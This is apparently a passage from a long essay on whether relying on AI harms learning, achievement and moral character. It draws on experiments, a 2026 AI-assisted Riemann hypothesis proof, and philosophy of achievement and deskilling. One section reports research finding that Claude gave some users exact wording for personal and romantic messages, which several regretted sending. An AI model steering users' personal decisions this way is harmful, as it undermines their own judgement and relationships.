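It is less clear why participants skipped problems. In *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a post on her teaching blog, Glessmer (2026) objects that people who earn a flat fee of about three dollars have good reason to finish fast. She adds that she wouldn't have felt like doing fractions either if someone had encouraged her to use AI and then suddenly removed it. The flat fee can't explain the whole result, because the people without AI had the same fee and solved more problems. But her objection suggests that some participants were annoyed or unwilling, which might wear off within hours. Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers change people's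 sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately, so they can't say how long the effect lasts.

### Chess players who knew better

The online participants had no particular reason to care about fractions. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much longer experiment with people who wanted to learn. They recruited 216 chess club members, all with at least a year of training, for twelve weeks of practice games against a computer.

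*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a website about the experiment, describes the two versions of the program. In both, players received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but the alert did not identify it. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed and explained it. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move and an explanation.

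Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and eleven times by the twelfth. They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so more than half of the gap must have another cause.

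The help itself is the most likely cause of the losses, which came from requests on positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. Asking about trivial positions, or ones far beyond the player's ability, made little difference. This is what one would expect if learners improve by working on problems they can solve with effort.

The players understood the problem. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," according to Knowledge at Wharton. Being more skilled did not protect players' learning. The more motivated players were harmed less than the others, but they still learned less than they would have without the button. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks after the training.

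The button did not leave anyone worse at chess than when they began. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club members who did not have the program, so a player who could choose only between the version with the button and no program should have chosen the version with the button.

### Whether learners freely choose the trade

The argument from efficiency holds that adults may skip work they dislike, so a learner seems entitled to give up some skill to save effort. That defence is strongest when she knows what she is giving up and would stand by the choice later. The Turkish students did not know what they were giving up. The chess players did, but many of them would not have stood by the choice. When asked which kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of those who had had the button chose no tips of any kind, more than chose any other option.

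Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in the kitchen. A person can freely press it a hundred times and still wish it weren't there. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) show how an extra option can make people worse off when resisting temptation takes effort. Economists usually assume that an extra option can't do this, because people can ignore it.

In their model, a person chooses between a short project that pays now and a long one that pays more in the next period. The value of her choice is:

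value = payoff now + payoff later − *α* × (*τ* − payoff now)²

Here *τ* is the largest payoff she could expect immediately, *α* measures how hard she finds it to resist, and the later payoff is already discounted for the wait. Suppose a novice succeeds half the time by hand and 90% of the time with AI. The payoff from success is 1 on the short project and 2 on the long one, and *α* is 0.5. Without AI, the most she can expect immediately is 0.5, from the short project. The long project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.875, so she prefers it.

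Once AI is available, the learner could expect 0.9 immediately. If she still does the long project by hand, its value to her drops to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.595. She does the same work and learns just as much, but she is worse off because she has to resist a stronger temptation.

If she lets AI do the long project, she gets 1.395, but in this model she remains a novice. An expert gets 1.5. A patient person will therefore accept 0.595 for one period to get 1.5 in every later one, while an impatient person will take 1.395 each time and never learn. Fudenberg and Levine also find cases in which AI encourages learning. An expert always has a good quick payoff to resist, which can make staying a novice more comfortable. AI gives novices a strong temptation too, which can remove that attraction.

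The model covers only the choice between delegating the work and doing it alone, so it can't explain why some ways of using AI work better than others. It still shows that ignoring an option can be a burden, which a supplier leaves out when saying that users wanted the button and that those who didn't could ignore it.

The finding doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much chess another adult should learn. Most of the players with the button did not ask for training without tips, and those who did were answering a question about training that might never happen. The finding is a stronger reason to let people remove the button in advance, when they aren't facing a difficult position. A school can reasonably go further and remove it for the children it is responsible for teaching.

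Making help slightly harder to get may be enough for some people. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when each request cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints. Both ideas are sensible, but the chess experiment did not test them, because it only compared having a help button that players could press at any time with having no button.

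### Thirty months of homework in China

None of these experiments lasted a full school year. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. The students began using AI on their own, at different times. The researchers compared the change in each student's results after starting with the change over the same period among students who hadn't yet started.

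When students used AI, their homework scores rose by 18% but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Their average time on an assignment dropped from 64 minutes to 45. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% to 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for at least five hours lost 30%.

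Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates did just as well in exams. Some readers took this as proof that AI is harmless when students use it intelligently. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, replies that such students were very rare. Strömberg told its author that, more than five months after starting with AI, only four students ever spent over 65 minutes on their homework. The two claims are compatible, since homework with AI may be harmless for students who keep working at it, even if few do so when nobody makes them.

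The loss is so large that it is hard to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The loss in the Turkish trial was similar in percentage terms but only about 0.2 standard deviations. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* raises the possibility that something else, such as parents leaving to work in another region, both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. It considers this a minor problem because students who didn't use AI almost never had such a large fall.

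That reply isn't decisive, because a student who stops caring about school has every reason to let AI do her homework. Nearly all the students whose marks were about to collapse might therefore have become AI users. The losses among heavier users fit this explanation as well as the idea that AI caused them. AI probably did harm many of these students, since they stopped doing work that used to teach them something, but the randomised trials are a better guide to how much harm to expect from AI itself. The estimated loss fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may have begun to adapt.

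### Learning from AI's answers

Some people learn a lot from AI even when it gives them finished work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents decided what to send. They resolved about 15% more problems per hour with it, and the newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

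When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still handled customers faster than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages are a fairly good test because the agents didn't choose when they happened. The agents might have become faster by learning good phrases without learning how the product works. Still, this is almost the reverse of what happened to the people who asked GPT-5 for answers to fraction problems.

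Similarly, in two experiments in *Learning Not Cheating* (Lira et al., 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters alone than people who had practised by hand. The advantages were 0.40 and 0.31 standard deviations, larger than the loss in Turkey, and they were still present a day later. The AI group had also spent less time and effort on the practice. People asked beforehand to predict the effect had expected practising with AI to harm later writing.

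In the second experiment, another group only read a letter written by AI and could not edit it, yet did just as well as those who had practised with the tool. The benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example. This weakens any simple rule that learning has to be hard, because people who have never seen a good cover letter can keep writing bad ones without finding out what is wrong with them.

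Cover letters may differ from the fractions because a finished letter shows how to write one. The reader can see how it opens and which achievements it mentions, and copy that next time. A good reply to an angry customer is similar, and the support agent also sees whether it worked. A learner can't tell from the answer 49/120 how to multiply fractions. In chess, even an explained move is little help in the next game, because the position will be different and the player must search for a move herself.

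Reading a dozen good reports would teach the successor how to organise two pages for busy managers, probably faster than trial and error. It would teach her less about finding the cause of a fall in sales, because a finished report leaves out the causes the analyst considered and rejected.

AI can also teach methods when someone sets it up to do so. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested maths help written by ChatGPT. People who received it improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given help written by human tutors. The World Bank cites AI tutoring in Nigeria that raised learning by 0.31 standard deviations. These results are more encouraging than the Turkish tutor's, which only matched a textbook. What the AI is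 compared with probably matters, because it is much easier to improve on no help than on a student's own practice.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a well-known study, adds little to either side. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from their own essays. But less brain activity is expected when ChatGPT does some of the writing, and it doesn't show that the person learned less. In a later session, the researchers took ChatGPT away from people who had been using it and gave it to people who had worked with neither tool, but only 18 people came back for this session, too few for firm conclusions.

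### What the learner still has to do

Across these studies, AI does the most harm when it supplies the step the learner is meant to practise, before she has tried it. How long she uses the tool matters less. An engineer can spend ten minutes asking an assistant how Trio works and still write the code herself, whereas a learner who takes a second to type "answer?" has nothing left to work out. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) likewise interprets earlier research as showing that learning depends on how the user and the assistant divide the reasoning, as well as on what information the assistant provides.

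Help after an attempt is usually safer, but it depends on which attempts the learner asks about. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. AI feedback improved their later play when it was on games that had gone badly, but made it worse when it was on games that had gone well. People were far more likely to ask for feedback after doing well.

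Learners can get better at using AI. Middle-school students who took a short course in generative AI asked more follow-up questions, judged the answers more accurately and did better on the tasks (Clerc et al., 2026). Students' ratings of their own skill with AI did not predict how well they did. The study measured performance with AI, so it doesn't show that the trained students learned more of the subject. The chess players already knew what to avoid, which is a reason not to rely on training alone.

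A test without AI gives learners a reason to practise and shows others whether they did. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a programming practice website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, so two users could submit equally good programs while only one of them was learning. Among users with no link to two elite contests, stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement. Among users who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a shift towards the same pattern was associated with better results without AI. The difference is probably due to who qualifies, rather than to AI practice suiting gifted people. Getting into the contest takes skill, so people who let AI replace their practice tend not to qualify, and those who do qualify are the ones who used it to practise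 more effectively.

The successor faces no such contest. If her company still hires juniors for this kind of work, it could have her write her own explanation for a fall in sales before she sees AI's. The evidence from the engineers and the chess players suggests this would protect her learning better than telling her to read AI's version carefully, though none of these experiments used sales reports.

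They also give little evidence about where she would be in five years. The Turkish students, the software engineers and the people doing fractions all took their tests within minutes of practising. Lira and colleagues waited a day, and the chess researchers waited some weeks. The Chinese and Codeforces studies covered years, but neither was randomised. A trainee who falls behind in her first month might catch up as soon as her job requires it, or she might fall further behind as she asks for more help, as the chess players did. The Chinese entrance exam results suggest she would fall further behind, but a trial that followed new employees for several years and regularly tested them without AI would be much better evidence.

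## Whether doing the work has value when AI's result is as good

A trainee who never learns to explain a fall in sales is worse off if she later has to explain one without AI. But if AI's reports were always right, the service never went down, and nobody at the company ever had to do this work by hand again, worries about errors, outages and lost skills would no longer apply. It would then be fair to ask whether she had lost anything at all.

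Someone who climbs for two days to reach a summit has achieved something by getting there, while someone who arrives by helicopter has not, even though both have the same view. Most climbers would turn down a free flight to the top. But a rescuer going to someone injured on the summit should not insist on walking up, because the purpose of the trip is to help the injured person.

Taking a helicopter to the top of a mountain deprives a climber of something, but not a rescuer who only needs to get there. Most paid work is more like the rescue. The managers want to know why sales fell, and they don't care how the analyst found out. But she may care, and the hard cases are those where the person doing the work values doing it, even though the people who receive it only need the result.

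### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford sets two conditions for an achievement in *Achievement* (2015). The process has to be difficult, which for Bradford means that it takes a lot of effort, and the person has to cause the result competently. She must understand how her actions lead to the result well enough that she doesn't get there by luck. A climber who loses the path in fog and stumbles onto the summit after a terrible day meets only the first condition. A passenger who gets there by helicopter meets neither, though the pilot may meet both. Didier Delsalle's 2005 helicopter landing on top of Everest, where the air is almost too thin to fly in, was a remarkable achievement in flying, not mountaineering.

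Scripter (2024) points out in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that the result itself doesn't have to be worth anything on this account. Running a marathon, for example, can be an achievement even if reaching the finish line has no value in itself. Bradford finds the value mainly in the use of will and reason that a hard task requires, and an equally good result from AI can't replace that. But an odd consequence of emphasizing effort is that a prodigy who plays a sonata easily seems to achieve less than someone who struggles through it. Counting years of practice as part of the effort solves this problem for most pianists, but not for a real prodigy, who needs little practice.

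John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, whose argument Scripter examines, built on Bradford's account to examine how automation affects work. They judge an achievement by four variables: the value of the output, the person's own causal contribution to it, the effort, time and stress it took, and whether the person did it voluntarily. No single variable is decisive. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. A professional may find the race easier than a beginner does, but only because of the effort she put into training. And making a task harder for no reason does not make completing it a greater achievement.

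Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to lower the first three. The result is an achievement gap, a good outcome that no human can claim as an achievement because a machine did the decisive work. The size of the gap depends on what the machine leaves people to do. It may replace a worker completely, or she may stay on to supervise it, maintain it or follow its orders. The weekly report could go any of these ways:

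| Arrangement | What happens to the report | What the analyst can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Total replacement | AI writes and sends it, and her job disappears | Nothing |
| Supervision | She decides what to investigate, and AI investigates | A good plan |
| Maintenance | She keeps the sales data flowing to AI and fixes faults | A system that works |
| Order-following | AI tells her which shops to ring and what to ask | Some phone calls |

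People who supervise AI keep the strongest claim to credit for the result, because they still do the creative part. People who maintain the system are more like a musician's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but don't play in it. But even supervisors can lose their claim if the machine finds its own methods. The programmers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, couldn't take credit for its best moves, because those moves surprised them as much as anyone.

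Danaher and Nyholm open their argument with Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player who had won 18 world titles when he lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, explaining that he would no longer be at the top even if he became the world's number one. His story is sad, but I think it fits the theory rather badly.

 

Lee's games against other people were as hard after 2016 as before, he won them by his own skill, and he had chosen to play them. He had lost the chance to be the best player, human or AI, a chance hardly anyone ever has. The case fits better if he played partly to find moves that nobody had found before, because AI had taken over much of that search.

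### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test, because the human and the machine worked together. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had run four machine checks on it and found no errors.

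It is hard to think of a more valuable output in mathematics than this proof, but knowing that the hypothesis is true is only part of its value. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed this for decades. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should take new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. The proof may well contain both, but people can't use the ideas until somebody understands them. Rubinstein's readable guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Some of the proof's value therefore depends on work that humans, probably with AI's help, have yet to do.

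Alpöge was unusually frank about what he and Claude each contributed. By his account, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the right setting for trying something similar on the real one. In a line that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes, he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links (a thousand when X is a million), which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He admitted that he had little mastery of this part of the subject and was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics.

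By Bradford's standard, Alpöge competently caused the first part of the proof and only some of the rest. He resembles an expedition leader who picked the mountain, found the route, and watched a stronger climber lead the final face. That leader has achieved a great deal but shouldn't say he climbed the face, and Alpöge doesn't claim to have done the rest of the proof himself.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have proved the hypothesis without months of Alpöge's guidance. This is probably true of the models of November 2026. Other results already need much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. If a later model could prove the hypothesis from one prompt, Alpöge's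 achievement would be no smaller, but few people would get to do anything like it again.

His commitment to the problem went back much further than 6 October, when his timeline of the argument begins, six weeks before the announcement. He had planned since his student days to attack it and had tried to learn every tool that might one day help. The last stretch involved all-nighters and took a physical toll. He did this voluntarily. He has a real achievement on all four variables, and the gap covers the part that Claude did alone.

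In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, observed that the model had drawn on difficult mathematics by humans, but he thought nobody should credit a human with the solution itself. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Reserving responsibility for humans makes good sense, because a person can answer for a mistake and be embarrassed by it. But a rule about whose name goes on a paper can't make the result that person's achievement.

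### Achievements that spread, and control that disappears

Scripter accepts that automation opens some achievement gaps, but doubts that it leaves people with fewer achievements overall. If AI takes over skin cancer diagnosis, a few specialists lose an achievement, but many doctors in poor or remote places can save patients they would have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". In an "achievement swap", the machine frees a worker for other tasks that are at least as good. Cash machines gave bank tellers more time to advise customers, and an economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced onerous calculation with equally difficult work that he enjoyed more.

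The swaps are convincing where they happen. Spread is more doubtful, because Scripter counts the rural doctor's success as an achievement partly because the patient would otherwise have died. By that reasoning, the helicopter passenger has achieved something too, since she would never have reached the summit on foot. Scripter sees the problem and imagines a company that gives ordinary people the power to cure any illness with a touch. These people would do enormous good without achieving anything. Scripter replies that real doctors still have to operate, choose treatments and persuade frightened patients, so medicine as a whole stays hard. That's true now, but the reply no longer holds if AI takes over those tasks as well.

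Scripter also argues that people may blame lost achievement when the real loss is control. Danaher and Nyholm's example of order-following is an Amazon warehouse, where workers follow a scanner's instructions on what to fetch and from where. But choosing a path between shelves was never much of an achievement, and the work is still exhausting, so by Bradford's standard a fast picker may achieve as much as ever. Workers now have less control, because the scanner directs their movements and lets managers track their pace. Scripter calls this an "autonomy gap". Mistaking it for a lack of achievement can lead to the wrong remedy. A manager might offer a prize for the fastest picker, for example, which wouldn't give workers any more control.

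The same goes for an analyst whose manager won't give her time to work out for herself why sales fell. She has a complaint about control even if the work was no great achievement. But autonomy can't be all that matters, because Alpöge kept full control of his project and still wrote that it was natural to feel the proof as an end and, for him, the loss of a guiding light.

### Goods that come only from taking part

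Alasdair MacIntyre gives a different account of what people can lose. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't care about the game but wants sweets. The child gets some for playing and more for winning. As long as sweets are all he wants, he has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and that if he cheats then, he will be defeating only himself.

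Sweets, pay and fame are external goods, which people can get in many ways. People can get internal goods only by taking part in a practice, which MacIntyre defines as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. He counts architecture and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips. He adds that people without experience of a practice can't properly judge its internal goods. If he is right, the analyst's successor is badly placed to judge whether she is missing anything.

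In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Albert Borgmann contrasts central heating with a wood stove. Both supply warmth, but the stove also gave a family a place to gather and work to share, such as cutting wood and keeping the fire going. Borgmann calls central heating a device, meaning that it supplies one thing easily and everywhere while hiding how it works. He wanted people to keep room in their lives for some activities that demand skill and attention, such as cooking a proper meal and eating it together. He didn't want them to give up central heating to do so.

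*The Wheelwright's Shop* (1923) illustrates what both men had in mind. In it, George Sturt describes the business in Farnham, in the south of England, that he took over from his father in 1884. His men made hubs of elm, which doesn't split easily when the spokes go in, spokes of oak, and rims of ash. They judged each piece of timber by eye and hand, and built each cart to suit a particular farmer's land and the ruts in the local roads. Much of this knowledge was impossible to write down. A farmer could buy a factory wheel, probably for less money, without knowing anything about timber. If the wheel is as good, the farmer loses very little, but the wheelwright loses his work with the timber, his customers, and his reason to know about either.

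Sturt eventually put in machines himself, and he wrote that the axes and adzes fell out of use from the first day. He had a business to keep going, so it would be unfair to call this a betrayal of the craft. MacIntyre's distinction explains why it was still a loss, since Sturt gave up internal goods to keep external ones.

AI can be a device in Borgmann's sense, as when the analyst types a request and gets a report but can't see how it was produced. It can also be used differently. Alpöge spent months arguing his way through number theory with Claude, enjoyed it, and now intends to understand the proof properly and simplify it. That looks much more like taking part in a practice than using a device.

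### Effort and drudgery

None of this makes effort good in itself. A climber who fills her rucksack with bricks makes her climb harder but no better. Effort can also fail to reach its goal. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. It took 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed to problems in it within hours, and mathematicians were still working through it four days later. If the draft is wrong, the 12 years won't make it a proof, although Masullo may have achieved other things along the way. If it is right, his work was no less difficult or competent because Claude reached a proof first.

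If needless difficulty earns no credit, and AI makes it needless to do the report by hand, then the analyst who spends four hours on it seems to be like someone carrying bricks for no reason. The climber's effort isn't needless, because climbing was her goal. The same is true of the analyst only to the extent that she wants the work as well as the report, perhaps because she enjoys the detective work or wants to understand the shops. That is a good reason for her to do it, but it gives her employer little reason to pay for the extra three hours. It also doesn't apply to someone who would rather be elsewhere, since adults may skip work they dislike.

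A lot of work also involves little achievement to lose. Danaher and Nyholm's example is a legal secretary who does nothing but staple papers together. Copying sales figures from one system to another isn't much better, and the old statistical calculations were hard without being rewarding. So the argument from achievement is a reason to keep perhaps one of the analyst's four hours of work, the one in which she worked out what had happened. But the dull parts of a job aren't always easy to separate from the interesting ones. A wheelwright learned about timber partly by doing dull work on it, and someone who hands over all the dull work may also give up what made the interesting work possible.

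### Whether a hobby is enough

The obvious reply is that people can still write essays and prove theorems by hand at weekends, just as they climb mountains that helicopters can reach. Computers have beaten the best chess players since Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess is thriving. Machines took over most knitting long ago, but people still knit, now mostly because they like it. A hobbyist's knitting is also more voluntary than that of a cottager who knitted to pay the rent.

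Chess and knitting are unusually favourable cases, though. A win at chess matters only because a person earned it, so a program that plays better doesn't give players what they wanted. Spectators and sponsors also still support a few players financially. Knitting requires only needles and wool, and it produces a jumper for someone.

A sales analyst has none of these advantages. She could still write her own explanation on Friday evenings for practice or for fun, but it wouldn't inform anyone, because the managers would already have a correct one. As Scripter explains, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther call this a "striving gap", meaning that people lose the chance to aim seriously at a valuable result through their work. Nurses and bridge-builders would have even fewer options, because no one would let amateurs care for patients or build bridges.

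Another problem is that hobbyists have less time to practice. Someone who practices four hours a week would need 70 years to match a seven-year apprenticeship at 40 hours a week, assuming both work the same number of weeks a year. Some amateurs find far more time, and many more could if AI ever freed people from having to earn a living. Pierre de Fermat did some of the best mathematics of the seventeenth century while working as a lawyer and official in Toulouse. But he had a good income, and other mathematicians wanted to know what he had found.

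MacIntyre thought that no practice lasts long without institutions to support it, such as schools, clubs and journals. These need money, and when a craft stops earning any, there may be nobody to train the next teacher. He also thought that institutions tend to corrupt practices by chasing money and status, so a craft that has lost its market might attract people who care about it more, though it would probably have fewer masters.

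Some handmade goods still sell because buyers care who made them. Sticks, an American furniture company, finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork because some customers will pay for a human touch. Few managers will ever care who wrote a sales report, so the analyst's best chance of keeping the part she enjoys is to do it at work, in time her employer agrees to give her.

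## Whether delegation weakens judgement and character

Some philosophers worry that heavy use of AI could weaken moral judgement, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it well. People need this ability in every job and outside work. An analyst who stops writing sales reports may miss the detective work but can still be a good colleague and a good sister. If her moral judgement weakened, she could become worse at both.

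### Vallor's argument

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of moral skill "moral deskilling". *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from an honest person, and eventually learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Good intentions can't replace this skill, because a well-meaning person without it may blurt out a friend's diagnosis at a birthday party. The skill doesn't guarantee good character either, since a person can use tact only to get her way.

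If judgement comes from practice, a machine that makes people's decisions takes away their chances to develop it. Vallor's main example is the use of force in war. Suppose an autonomous weapon picks targets and a soldier can only approve or veto them. He may have a fraction of a second for each decision and dozens of machines to watch, so he won't learn much about when to fire. He also becomes a poor supervisor of decisions he no longer makes himself.

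Vallor supposes that the machine might choose targets more justly than soldiers do, since it feels no anger or fear, and she accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count in its favour. But she thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, so an army whose members no longer had it would have lost something even if its machines behaved perfectly. The army would also be in danger in any situation its rules didn't clearly cover.

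The same argument applies to caring for people. *Rituals and Machines* (Wong, 2019) explains Vallor's example of robot carers. Nurses learn how to comfort frightened patients by doing it, and they would get less practice if robots took over. *Carebots and Caregivers*, an earlier paper by Vallor, argues that philosophers had neglected what caring for someone does for the carer. She would still welcome robots that took over specific exhausting tasks and left nurses free to care for patients.

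### A difficult message

Suppose the analyst promised to look after her mother for a weekend so that her brother could go away. On Tuesday she found out that she had to work, but she didn't tell him until Friday night. He hasn't spoken to her since. She asks a chatbot to write him an apology and sends it as written.

To write the apology herself, she would have had to work out what she was apologising for. She may have had no choice about cancelling, but she could have told him three days earlier. She would have had to imagine Friday night from his side, with a hotel booked and a bag packed, and ask herself whether she was sorry or just wanted the silence to end. She would also have had to decide what she was willing to offer. If she took the next two weekends, she would give up her own time, whereas "let me know if I can help" would commit her to nothing. Halfway through, she might have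 realised that she ought to ring him instead.

The chatbot can write gracefully about any of this, but only if she mentions it. If she leaves out that she knew on Tuesday, the apology will leave it out too. A person who explains the whole quarrel honestly and asks for help with the wording has still done most of the moral work, while someone who types "my brother is annoyed that I cancelled, write something nice" has skipped nearly all of it.

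She also learns less from his reply. If he rejects an apology she wrote herself, she finds out that she misjudged what had hurt him, but if the chatbot wrote it, she can blame the chatbot.

People can learn from using borrowed words. Wong describes a Confucian account of virtue, in which people become good partly by following shared rituals that prescribe how to behave towards others. A mourner may learn what the occasion requires by offering the customary condolences, even without having composed them. The analyst might learn from the chatbot that a good apology names the offence, just as people who read a well-written cover letter later wrote better ones themselves. But she wouldn't learn how to find out what went wrong from a finished apology, or from a finished sales report.

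Some people send personal messages written by AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. In some, users came back dozens of times for romantic messages, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. Users severely outsourced their personal decisions and actions in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Milder problems were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort what users believed, valued or did, compared with under 1% of those about software.

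In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

These people had acted against their own judgement, but they evidently hadn't lost it, since they could tell that the message was wrong. Sharma and colleagues say that they measured what happened to users, not whether anyone's abilities declined, and that they could count regret only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who could no longer tell a sincere apology from a hollow one would have no regret to mention, so a study like this would miss the people Vallor is most worried about.

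### Skills and capacities

Most people would agree that losing some skills does no harm. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) tries to explain why losing others does. Ferdman distinguishes particular skills, such as weaving baskets or writing code, from a few core human capacities: to know, to create, to relate to other people and treat them well, and to exert one's will. Losing a skill may be harmless, because it can free people to develop others. She thinks losing a capacity is always a cause for concern, because using these capacities well is part of a good human life.

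The will is especially important because developing any of the other capacities takes effort. The experiments with fractions and reading questions suggest that AI might make people less willing to persevere for at least a few minutes. If it does, the other capacities could suffer too.

We can't use Ferdman's distinction to sort tasks neatly into those that are safe to delegate and those that aren't, because people can use a capacity only by doing particular tasks. The apology calls for both a skill with words and the capacity to relate to a brother. Even writing code, which she lists among the harmless losses, can exercise the capacities to know and to create. Whether giving up a task harms someone therefore depends on what else they do. Ferdman accepts this, and doesn't object to a washing machine, or to an assistant that arranges someone's day while they use their capacities elsewhere.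 She worries about the cumulative effect of AI taking over writing, planning, searching and deciding all at once.

Ferdman thinks people develop capacities slowly, by practising with others. A good mentor shows a learner how to do something and why it is worth doing well. A child who watches her father apologise to a neighbour learns what to say, and also sees that he thinks an apology is worth some embarrassment. Ferdman calls this "shared valuing", and thinks it is much easier to achieve in person. Before chatbots, the analyst might have asked a friend what to say to her brother. The friend might have told her that she always leaves things too late, and the conversation might have brought the two friends closer.

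Ferdman calls an environment hostile to capacities if it gives people few invitations to use them and discourages people from making up for the loss elsewhere. A library, for example, invites people to read. An AI assistant invites its user to ask for a plan, such as one for finding a partner or settling a quarrel with a friend, and then to follow it. A good human mentor would eventually step back and let the user plan for herself, but the assistant is always available and keeps offering help.

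One response is to tell people to use AI less, or more thoughtfully. Ferdman thinks this asks them to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from Mitcham. Resisting takes willpower, which is one of the capacities at risk. People must also value the capacity they are protecting, but they learn to value it by developing it, so those who have developed it least have the least reason to resist. If many people delegate, there are also fewer mentors to learn from. Charles Ess, who writes about the ethics of technology, similarly fears that AI is undermining people's opportunities to acquire virtues as well as to practise them.

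The chess players who kept pressing the help button, although they knew it would not help them win later, are good evidence for Ferdman's point about willpower. She proposes that designers build assistants that work as practice tools, with time limits, some surprising suggestions, and encouragement to go and talk to people. A user can already ask a chatbot to make her less dependent on it, but few will think to. These proposals are reasonable but untested, and companies that profit from frequent use may not want to adopt them. It is still fair to expect the analyst to think about her brother and write one apology herself, even if it may be too much to expect her to resist a convenient tool every day for decades.

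### Whether the loss spreads

Ferdman's argument holds only if the damage spreads from particular tasks to general capacities. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give a reason to doubt that it does. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. They expect people who hand a skill over entirely to AI to lose it or never learn it. But basic abilities are hard to change. People who train on memory exercises, for example, get better at those exercises, but their general memory hardly improves.

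This is good evidence against the fear that using a chatbot will make people generally less intelligent. It isn't conclusive, because those studies gave people extra practice, whereas using AI reduces practice. Losing practice might lower an ability even if extra practice does little to raise it. Cash and colleagues note that schooling appears to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could do so too.

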